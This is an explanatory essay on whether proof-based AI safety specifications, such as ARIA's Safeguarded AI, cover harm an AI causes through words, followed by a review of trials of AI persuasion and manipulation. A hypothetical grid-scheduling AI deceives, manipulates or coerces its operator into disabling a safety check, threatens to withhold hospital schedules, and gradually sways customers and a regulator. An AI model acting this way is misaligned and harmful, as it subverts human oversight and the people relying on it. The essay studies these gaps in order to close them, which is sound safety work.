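# Persuasion and manipulation through the communication channels that AI safety specifications permit

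## How a proven-safe AI system can still talk to people

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for using powerful AI systems only when a mathematical check supports the claim that they are safe. Developers now rely mostly on testing. Evaluators ask a model many questions, skilled users try to provoke bad behaviour, and the company releases the model if nobody finds much. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) object that testers can always miss something. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They want something closer to the engineering case for a bridge, with a stated limit on how often the system may fail and a checkable argument that it stays under that limit.

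Researchers mostly propose physical limits, such as that nobody gets hurt, no power line carries too much current, and no DNA synthesiser produces a pathogen. But many useful AI systems also produce text, and a person who reads it may do something the AI system could not do itself. Physical limits may not rule out harm that a system causes only through words, and whether they can seems to depend a good deal on which limit is chosen.

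A hypothetical AI system, the grid adviser, schedules an electricity grid by deciding how much each power station should produce. It is also allowed to write to the control-room operator, the public and the regulator. Its messages to each of them go through a permitted channel, meaning a route by which the specification lets the system's output reach a human mind.

### World model, specification, verifier

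A guarantee of this kind needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. Dalrymple and colleagues formally define it as a function that takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the AI system will observe. It returns a set because the modellers may not know the odds. The grid adviser's model would include power stations, lines, weather, demand and equipment failure rates.

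The *safety specification* formally defines which effects are acceptable. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a world model and a policy, which is the AI system's rule for choosing actions. The number might be the probability that no line overloads in the next day. The *verifier* is an algorithm that computes or bounds this number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls within a permitted range. In the strongest versions, the verifier checks a proof. Finding the proof may take great intelligence, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it, so the people who rely on the proof don't need to understand or trust the AI system.

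All of this holds only relative to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how much model error could matter. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model satisfies it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in ten thousand and n is a thousand, that lower bound is about 90%. A scheduler that acts every five minutes takes a thousand steps in about three and a half days. The true probability may well be higher, but the proof doesn't establish that. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on some beliefs about the world, and a model at least lets people inspect them. That seems fair, though safety then depends a lot on whoever writes the model.

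This design allows the AI system to talk to people. Older proposals for "boxing" a dangerous AI tried to limit the kinds of channel through which it could affect the world. In a guaranteed-safe design, the verifier is the barrier, and it lets through any kind of output if the proof succeeds. Dalrymple and colleagues list, among other examples, a medical agent that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatments, so its entire product is advice to people.

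### The injury specification

The best-known attempt to put this into practice is Safeguarded AI, a research programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) includes a sample specification, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

Pr over ω [ ∃v : Harmed(v) in World(AIController, ω) and ¬Harmed(v) in World(DoNothing, ω) ] < 10⁻⁴

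ω stands for one complete outcome of everything uncertain, including the weather and each equipment fault. For each ω, the model runs history twice, once with the AI controller in charge and once with a policy called DoNothing. An ω counts against the AI system if some person v is harmed under the controller but not under DoNothing. The total probability of all such ω must be below one in ten thousand.

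Because v is the same person in both runs, the formula does not let benefits to some people offset harm to others. An adviser that saves ten people from a blackout but electrocutes an eleventh has failed in that ω. However, the formula does not count harm to people who would have been harmed anyway, so the choice of DoNothing is important. If DoNothing means that no schedule reaches the power stations, the grid collapses in almost every baseline run and many people are harmed, so any harm the adviser does to those same people is not counted. A sensible baseline for the grid would keep the old scheduling software running.

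The first version of the thesis uses the predicate "Harmed", but the revised version, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), uses "Injured". The difference is large here because someone could argue that a person who has been tricked has been harmed, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves call harm a vague predicate with disputed edge cases. An injury is something a hospital can record. "A person is injured" could be called a physical predicate, a condition stated in observable physical terms, and it is clearer because it leaves out everything that happens only in someone's head.

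### Where the ARIA programme stands

The programme has since changed course. The original plan had one strand for tools, one for training specialised AI systems that would use the tools, and one for applications such as balancing electricity grids. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025) announced that the agency would no longer invest in the specialised systems, because general frontier models had improved faster than expected, and would broaden the tools instead.

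A second thesis followed in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that the programme has cancelled its training strand and moved £18 million from it to tools. She gives another reason for the change, which is that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The programme therefore now aims to make society more resilient. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, and it is due to end in late 2027.

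The list of possible later applications still includes grids and the comparison with a do-nothing baseline. Ammann also describes "certified decision-support", such as a planning tool whose recommendations carry guarantees relative to a formal model. A recommendation has an effect only when somebody reads it and acts on it. The question of what a guarantee covers when the output is advice therefore arises from the programme's own plans.

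### Where a message enters the model

Suppose the grid adviser sends the operator a message at 2:00 p.m. recommending that they switch off the contingency check, a separate program that blocks any schedule under which the loss of one line would overload another. The adviser has no access to this program, but the operator does. The operator reads the message, believes it, and switches the check off at 2:15. Three hours later, a line fails and its neighbour overloads. Part of the city loses power, and someone falls down a stairwell in the dark.

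The injury predicate is false when the adviser sends the message, when the operator believes it, and when the check goes off. It becomes true only when someone is injured on the stairs.

The specification as a whole can still account for this injury, because it covers the entire course of events, including what happens in the stairwell, and doesn't exempt injuries that involve a human decision. Under DoNothing, the adviser sends no message, the check stays on and nobody falls, so the injury counts against the adviser. But it counts only if the world model includes the effect of the on-screen text on the operator's actions.

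To illustrate how much that connection matters, suppose that while the check is off, the chance of a fault that injures someone is one in a thousand.

- If the modellers left the operator out, the text has no path to the power lines. The message adds zero to the probability of injury and the proof goes through.
- If they gave the operator a 5% chance of complying, the message adds 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 × 10⁻⁵. On its own that is inside the bound of 10⁻⁴, so the proof can still go through.
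- If they modelled the operator by nondeterminism, they assigned no probabilities and allowed for any behaviour within a set. The guarantee must then hold for the operator who always complies. The message adds 10⁻³, ten times the bound, and the verifier rejects it.

The grid and the message are the same each time, but the verdict changes with the few lines of the model that describe the operator. Dalrymple and colleagues rule out omitting the operator, at least on paper, by requiring the model to include every future effect relevant to the specification, and to overestimate such effects where feasible. A system whose model omits the operator is therefore not guaranteed safe in their sense, but the proof checker would still accept the proof because it only compares the proof with the model. Modelling the operator as nondeterministic is the cautious choice, but if the operator might do anything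 after reading any message, even a weather report fails the check. Most of the difficulty in verifying speech comes from modelling people between these extremes.

A specification can restrict the relation between an AI system's inputs and outputs without any world model, so a verifier could perhaps inspect the text directly without modelling the operator. ARIA notes, however, that this is not enough for any physical kind of safety. For example, "Switch off the contingency check" is good advice when the check is faulty and keeps disconnecting healthy lines, but terrible advice on most other days. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts outside the conversation. They add that one could forbid the chatbot to give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but this would require a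 reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

### The hope that a short list is enough

The reasoning for using predicates as narrow as injury, even though people care about much else, goes back to a draft from December 2022. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, proposed the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerning duties and prohibitions). It holds that a fairly short list of prohibitions would be enough for existential safety, which means avoiding human extinction and comparable catastrophes.

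More exactly, the hypothesis concerns features of the possible histories in a world model. Each feature has a value of zero or less, where zero means full compliance. The hypothesis is that some set of these features is understandable to people, that keeping them all near zero makes existential safety highly probable, and that doing so is feasible with technology within reach. Because the values cannot rise above zero, an AI system gains nothing more once it fully complies, whereas a system that has to maximise something without a ceiling will keep pushing it higher.

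This approach is attractive because nobody has to write down human values. The list only needs to be stronger than "do not kill everyone" and can be far weaker than everything that humanity would endorse on reflection. Such a system would give people time to work on the harder problem with less at stake, though it would not cure cancer out of concern for patients. Dalrymple compares this to hearing, where you can be confident that a sound below 80 decibels will not damage your ears without understanding anything about music.

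The illustration also shows why persuasion is a problem. An 80-decibel limit protects the ear from every possible sound, but it doesn't restrict what a song's words can persuade the listener to do.

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that persuasion is only catastrophic if it leads to some catastrophe, and that if the list forbids the catastrophe, a good enough world model will trace it back to the AI's words, so manipulation needs no entry of its own. This reply works better for quick, violent outcomes than for the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which Dalrymple and colleagues name as a danger alongside extinction. People could hand over control of their institutions one reasonable-looking decision at a time, without anyone being injured. If a list of physical prohibitions misses that, it needs an entry for illegitimate influence, defined in a way that a verifier can use.

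### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed the existing definitions and found that they draw on four concepts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Each captures a real aspect of manipulation but is awkward to formalise.

An AI system has an *incentive* to change a person if the change would increase its reward in training. Researchers can show this with a causal influence diagram, a graph that links the system's decisions, the relevant facts about its environment and its reward. The incentive exists if a path runs from decision to reward through the person. If the grid adviser's reward includes the operator's satisfaction ratings, such a path runs through the operator's opinions. Incentive is probably the easiest of the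 four concepts to express mathematically. But a system may never learn to act on an incentive, and an untrained network without one could produce a manipulative sentence by chance.

The *intent* criterion is meant to distinguish systematic behaviour from accidents. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which they note implies nothing about whether it has a mind. Intent is hard to measure because the available tests require knowing the system's own world model and goals, which nobody can simply look up in a language model. However, a definition without intent would also count a system as manipulative if it produced a covert and harmful message once by chance while exploring.

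*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is likely to be a prerequisite for manipulation, and they use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. A person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) instead defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's rational capabilities, at least in typical cases. It describes covertness as common in manipulation but neither necessary nor sufficient for it. This view seems stronger, because an operator may notice that a message is meant to frighten them and still be frightened into complying.

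The remaining element is *harm*, which usually means that the person would have been better off without the influence. Judging this requires a baseline. If the baseline is the person's state beforehand, every newspaper harms its readers, because it changes their beliefs. If the baseline is how the person would have changed without the AI system, somebody has to estimate that change and decide which departures from it are bad, and that decision quickly becomes political. Some definitions drop harm and treat all intentional influence as manipulation. Under such a definition, a tutoring program could not do its job, which is to change what its students believe about mathematics.

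The four kinds of influence are easier to tell apart when the grid adviser uses each for the same aim, such as getting the contingency check switched off.

*Persuasion*, in the broad sense, means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them. The adviser persuades fairly if, for example, it shows the operator records of eleven times this week when the check disconnected a healthy line, explains why it is asking for the check to be turned off, and leaves the operator to judge.

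*Deception* means intentionally causing someone to believe something the speaker believes is false, and it does not require a false statement. Carroll and colleagues imagine someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. The adviser could similarly deceive by reporting the same eleven disconnections and omitting that nine came from a sensor that engineers have since replaced.

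The adviser could *manipulate* the operator without deception. It could save its request for four in the morning, near the end of the operator's double shift, when they reason worst, and put a countdown beside it. It would have asserted nothing false and caused no particular false belief.

*Coercion* removes the operator's acceptable alternatives without impairing their reasoning. For example, the adviser says it will send no schedule for the hospital district until the operator turns off the check.

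The boundary between deception and manipulation is disputed. Carroll and colleagues count deception as a special case of manipulation, while Gabriel and colleagues note that philosophers have argued both for this view and for the reverse. The fair case can also end badly. If the adviser is honestly mistaken about the check, the operator has heard honest reasons and the lights still go out. Even a perfect definition of manipulation would therefore not cover all the harm that words can do.

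### Three tests for the grid adviser

We assume from here on that everything technical about the grid adviser works: the verifier has no bugs, the proof is valid, and the model gets the physics right. Every schedule respects the bound on injuries and the limits on line loads. The adviser controls only the schedule and its own text. Three cases test any property meant to make the text safe too. In each case, the property should block the bad message but allow ordinary useful messages, such as a warning that a transformer is overheating. Without the second requirement, an adviser that never writes to anyone would be a trivial solution.

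In the **operator test**, the adviser uses any of the means above to talk the operator into switching off the contingency check. This is the easiest of the three cases for a physical specification to cover, because one person acts, the physical consequences follow within hours, and the injury specification can include them if the model includes the operator.

The adviser writes a short note on the monthly bill of two million customers. Over a year, the notes make people slightly more inclined to believe that independently owned solar panels cause blackouts. How much AI-written text changes beliefs is an empirical question, but the shift here need not be large. If one customer in a hundred changes their mind, that is 20,000 people, enough to decide a close local vote on who may connect to the grid. No customer could identify a wrong the adviser did them. No one is injured, so the injury predicate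 is false throughout, and it would still be false if it were evaluated using a perfect model of all two million customers' minds.

Suppose a rule requires a power grid to keep enough spare capacity to replace its largest power station. The AI adviser's quarterly reports to the regulator are accurate but emphasize what the spare capacity costs. After two years, the regulator halves the requirement. If the adviser's specification includes the clause "keep the reserve that the regulator requires", a schedule that would have failed the check before the change now passes, and the verifier has worked correctly both times. Any harm may come in a cold winter long after the period the proof covers, following a decision that a public body took lawfully and for stated reasons. The regulator might even have been right, because spare capacity is expensive, and pointing this out is part of an adviser's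 job.

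## How much AI conversation changes beliefs

The grid examples so far use invented numbers for how people respond to text, such as a 5% chance that the operator complies or one customer in a hundred changing their mind. Controlled trials of AI persuasion, with more than 100,000 participants in total, give some idea of which numbers are realistic.

In most of the trials, participants rate how far they agree with a statement from 0 to 100, then chat by text with a language model that the researchers have told to argue for one side, and then rate the statement again. A control group has no conversation or chats about something neutral. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. Because it is an average and not the percentage of people who changed sides, an effect of ten points could mean that everybody moved a little or that a few people moved a long way.

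### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In the largest of these projects, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. They varied the model, its training and its instructions to find out which affected how persuasive it was.

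Size mattered somewhat. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive. Post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that seem to differ only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also built a reward model, which predicts how far a given reply will change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with an older GPT-4o. (The reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the small model had considerable help.)

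Tailoring arguments to each person's psychology, which many people have worried AI systems will do, added only about 0.4 points of persuasion, and no method of tailoring added more than one. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked much better, producing an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as reframing the issue in moral terms, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

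The researchers used a language model with web search to check 466,769 of the claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. They compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Accuracy fell in the most persuasive settings. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with every setting chosen to maximise persuasion would have an effect of about 16 points, or 26 among people who started out opposed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it said more false things and persuaded people no better. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims quickly.

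This is a slight problem for the grid adviser, which has records of eleven real incidents where the contingency check disconnected healthy lines. A message listing them would be the kind that was most persuasive here.

A note on a customer's bill is a static message, because the customer can't reply to it. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested static messages, of 200 words each. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the written message with one model and 52% more with another, which implies that the written messages shifted opinion by about seven points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages clearly beat a generic one. The two studies roughly agree about tailoring. They differ on interaction, where Hackenburg's larger sample was probably better able to detect a difference of three points.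 Either way, a static message can shift opinion, at least when researchers pay people to read it.

### Voters and believers in conspiracies

Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's views of actual candidates. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Support for the candidate the model argued for rose by 2 to 3 points, and people who had opposed that candidate moved further than people who already agreed. Accounts differ on which camp moved most. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump, while *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that Trump voters moved 3.9 points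 towards Harris.

Few people changed how they meant to vote. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, David Rand, a senior researcher on the project, put the share at about one in 25 in the United States and one in ten in similar experiments in Canada and Poland. Some of those people might have changed their minds anyway. But Vargiu and Nai point out that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, so even the American result is large by campaign standards.

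Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. If manipulation has to be covert, this was ordinary persuasion, and it still worked. Requiring the grid adviser to announce its aims might therefore not make its messages less effective.

Conversations with AI can also change conspiracy beliefs, which people often assume are immune to argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) cites two studies of this. In a 2024 trial by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, a chatbot talked people out of such beliefs, and the researchers followed up two months later. A 2026 paper by Costello and colleagues reports that language models can also talk people into them.

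### Contests with expert persuaders

A modeller also needs to know whether an AI system persuades people any better than a person would. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) matched people at random with either a language model or a human persuader, without telling them which, to discuss one of ten British policy questions. They recruited increasingly skilled human persuaders, including debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

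| Persuader | Average shift compared with control, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

During eight hours of coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any stage of their earlier conversations. They improved by one point, which may have been chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI's average.

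The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. These models won by saying more, which counts against the idea that AI persuades through an unusually deep understanding of people. Saying more is very easy for a computer, though, and participants were poor at judging what they were told. Their sense of whether their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were false.

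### From opinions to actions

Trials that measure actions are closer to the operator test than trials that measure opinions, because a control-room operator does damage by switching off the contingency check, not by coming to dislike it.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports studies in which 14,779 British adults considered real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. These figures are shares of people, unlike points on an opinion scale.

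The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most petition signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting people to sign. It still raised signing by 16 points, while the best strategy, which let the model combine several techniques, raised it by 24. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour, but with only 15 conditions in one study and eight in the other, they could easily have missed a moderate one. They also found that the chatbot changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed with the petition, but produced signatures mainly among people who already supported it. An operator who has been annoyed by a faulty check for months would be like the existing supporters, so the adviser would only need to get them to act.

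Persuading people to give money is a harder test than persuading them to sign something. In the last study of the contest with experts, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. People who talked to one of them gave 6.6 pence more on average than a control group, while people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group. These sums are small, and the effect may not extend to larger donations or to breaking a safety rule at work.

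### Manipulative tactics and whether they work

None of the trials so far separates fair persuasion from manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to do this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to favour a particular investment fund. In one condition they told the model to use manipulative tactics. In another they gave it no such instruction and told it not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

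The researchers measured *propensity*, which is how often the model's messages contain any of eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception, and *efficacy*, which is how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour. They measured propensity in the public policy experiments, where 30.3% of messages contained at least one tactic when the model had instructions to manipulate, and 8.8% when it did not.

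The first group received more than three times as many manipulative messages as the second, but changed their minds at about the same rate. Among participants who began on the other side of the policy question, about 49% switched in the first group and 46% in the second, a difference that could be chance. If the tactics were what moved people, the first group should have switched much more often. Only 31% of those who read the cards switched.

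The results for money were mixed. In the finance experiments, participants could stake what looked like a real bonus on their chosen strategy. About 62% did so after talking to the model instructed to manipulate, 60% after talking to the model without those instructions, and 52% after reading the cards. On public policy, the difference in donations was too small to be sure of. In the health experiments, the model had no clear effect on spending, and the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one domain or country can't be assumed to hold in another. If they are right, an AI system's persuasiveness can't be measured once and entered into a world model as a single number.

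Appeals to fear and guilt were more common in conversations where people were not persuaded, perhaps because the model used them when somebody was already resisting. Attacks on an out-group and attempts to make people distrust their sources of information were associated with successful persuasion. The researchers didn't assign the tactics at random, so the experiment doesn't establish that any of them caused the outcome.

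The tactic counts are also not fully reliable. A second language model identified the tactics, and it agreed with expert labels about 95% of the time on clear examples but with human labels only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. If the grid adviser's specification banned these eight tactics and a similar model enforced the ban, that filter would miss some cases and wrongly block others. Even a perfect filter would probably leave most of the adviser's influence in place.

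Telling people about the tactics may work better than counting them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For some of them, an interface labelled the manipulative tactics as they appeared and explained whose interests they might serve. These people's beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's aim. The American voters, by contrast, had only a general warning, and their beliefs shifted anyway. However, the researchers knew about the hidden aim because they had designed the chatbot, whereas nobody would know in advance that the grid adviser had one.

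### Records of ordinary use

In all of these trials, a researcher told the model to persuade. Most people who use a chatbot want help with something, and nobody has told the chatbot to change their views. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025.

They looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could give the user false beliefs about reality, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead to actions that don't fit the user's values. A small model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient standard, because a rater who always answered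 "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe".

Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds were rarer. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a conspiracy theory that the model had endorsed or regretting sending a message that it had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They think the true rates are higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice seldom return to tell it. But the study had no control group, and some of these users would have held the same beliefs without Claude.

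The usual mechanism was flattery. Users brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, and the model agreed too readily. Unlike an adviser pursuing its own aim, a model can do this without having any aim. Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average, so developers who train on such ratings may teach a model to flatter more.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. The low rate for software development doesn't establish that a grid operator is at low risk, because the rating scheme concerns decisions that involve personal values and treats help with technical tasks as harmless. It might miss an operator who got used to letting the adviser settle every technical question.

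### How long the effects last and what they cost

Most of the immediate effect goes away.

| Trial | Immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on British political issues (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | about 10 points | 36% to 42% of the effect after one month |
| Chatbots on US candidates (Vargiu and Nai, describing Lin and colleagues) | 2 to 3 points | about a third after one month |
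| AI on British policy (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Human persuaders in the same trial | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, which could be zero |
| AI on charitable giving in the same project | 21.3 pence of a £1 bonus | no detectable effect on a new donation after about 4.5 months |

How much this matters depends on what the adviser wants. In the operator test, the effect has to last only the fifteen minutes until the operator reaches for the switch. The customers would receive a new note every month for a year. About a seventh of the AI's effect on British policy views survived for roughly ten months, whereas almost nothing would have been left if the remaining effect had shrunk by 60% each month. This suggests that whatever survives the first few weeks then fades slowly, though comparing different trials is risky. Twelve notes might therefore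 add up to noticeably more than one, but people might also get bored and stop reading them. None of these trials tested a year of repeated messages.

The increase of 19.7 percentage points in the petition trial means about five conversations for each additional signature. If a campaign had to pay people £12 an hour to take part, as the researchers did in the contest with experts, a seven-minute conversation would cost £1.40 and each extra signature roughly £7. The model's text would probably add only a few pence per conversation, so nearly all of the cost would be in getting people to take part. The human fundraisers earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23 and raised an additional 6.6 pence for the charity, though no real campaign would pay that rate.

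### From paid participants to a control room

Probably the best argument for doubting that AI persuasion will have large effects is also about attention. Outside an experiment, few people will spend a quarter of an hour discussing policy with a chatbot unpaid. Those who do will also hear from friends, newspapers and rival chatbots. Vargiu and Nai raise this doubt about election campaigns, and Hackenburg and colleagues raise it about their own results in all three projects. They add that the number of people who see a message can matter more for mass persuasion than how persuasive the message is.

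People can also discount a source they distrust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. ChatGPT was less persuasive with people who saw it as politically biased.

These objections seem sound for election campaigns and fairly sound for the notes on electricity bills, which most customers probably won't read. They are much weaker for the operator, whose job includes reading what the adviser sends. The operator also has reason to trust the adviser. The persuaders in the contest with experts were strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a message can be unusually effective when it comes from someone the reader knows. *Artificial Influence*, a 2023 analysis of AI-driven persuasion, argues that long one-to-one contact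 would allow subtler forms of influence than a single conversation does. After a year of good schedules, the operator would trust the adviser somewhat as they would a colleague, and none of the trials comes close to testing persuasion in a relationship like that.

An operator has some protections that the participants lacked, such as training, written procedures and a supervisor. The trials provide only limited evidence of how much expertise helps. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. But the more knowledgeable group were members of the public who follow the news, and the figures compare the AI with human persuaders rather than with no persuasion.

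Even less can be said about AI systems far more persuasive than those tested so far. If their advantage comes from the number of claims they make, it should level off, because people can read only so fast. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention theories that human psychology puts hard limits on persuasion. But even fairly simple training methods aimed directly at persuasion made the tested systems more persuasive. Nobody knows where the limit is, or whether a system that reached it would still rely on lists of facts.

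This evidence makes it hard for the modeller to choose the operator's chance of complying. In the earlier calculation, a message that recommended switching off the check passed the verifier when that chance was 5%, but it would have failed at 10%. A seven-minute conversation raised petition signing by about 20 percentage points. If the message had the same effect on the operator, it would add 2 × 10⁻⁴ to the probability of injury, twice the permitted total. A trained operator would presumably be more reluctant to disable a safety system than a member of the public is to sign a petition, though perhaps not if they already thought the system was broken. A modeller could reasonably choose 2% or 20%, but the proof would succeed only with the lower number.

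## Preserving boundaries around people

Whether the grid adviser's message passed the verifier depended on how likely the operator was to comply, which nobody knows how to measure. That likelihood would matter much less if the specification forbade the adviser from interfering with the operator's mind. Some researchers hope to write such a rule in terms of *boundaries*, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin and senses, or a country's border. Whatever is inside a boundary runs its own affairs only as long as it controls what comes in, so an AI system that left everyone's boundaries intact would already be a good part of the way to being safe.

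Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, worked out the mathematics of boundaries in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), and Dalrymple wanted to build safety specifications on this work. Chris Lakin has collected writing on the idea and argued for it, often calling boundaries "membranes". In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), Lakin applies it to minds as well as bodies, arguing that nobody has manipulated you unless they have violated your mental boundary. If a verifier could check for such violations, it would cover the manipulation that a list of physical prohibitions misses.

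### Why not use preferences

Critch would rather treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, unlike the more familiar plan of having an AI system learn what people want and act on it. One reason is that outside observers can agree about boundaries. In principle, you can measure in bits whether information gets from outside a cell to inside it, whereas you can only infer what somebody wants from how they behave. Critch also suspects that colonies of living things tend to develop standard ways of respecting each other's boundaries, because rules stated in widely shared concepts are easier to agree on. He labels this speculation, though he thinks a theorem could be proved along these lines.

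Dalrymple's reasons were more practical. Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes him as calling the defence of existing beings' boundaries "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic" as human values. The rule covers violence and pandemics, which come from outside the boundary, but doesn't require an AI system to cure cancer, which grows inside it.

Lakin's *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023) reports a proposal for a "night watchman", an AI system that guarantees everyone basic security and does nothing else. Its score would be that of the citizen who had suffered the worst boundary breach or the worst shortage of basic resources. Small benefits to millions of people therefore couldn't make up for a serious breach of one person's boundary.

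In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a written exchange with Lakin, Dalrymple says he ultimately wants to formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. Manipulation would presumably count as disrespecting autonomy. He and Lakin agree that boundaries can't cover all of safety, and that a specification would need separate entries for things like clean air and water.

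### Critch's measure of infiltration

Critch divides the world at each moment t into four parts. For the grid operator, they would be roughly these:

- V, the *viscera*, is everything inside, which here mostly means the brain.
- P, the *passive boundary*, is what the surroundings mainly control, such as the state of the eyes and ears.
- A, the *active boundary*, is what the operator mainly controls, such as speech and hand movements.
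- E, the *environment*, is everything else, including the adviser's screen.

P and A together form a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that screens the inside off from the outside. If you already know the state of the blanket and the inside, learning about the outside tells you nothing more about what the inside will do next. Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures how far this fails. He calls the inward leak infiltration:

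Infil(φ) := Agg over t ≥ 0 of Mut over φ [ (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ) ]

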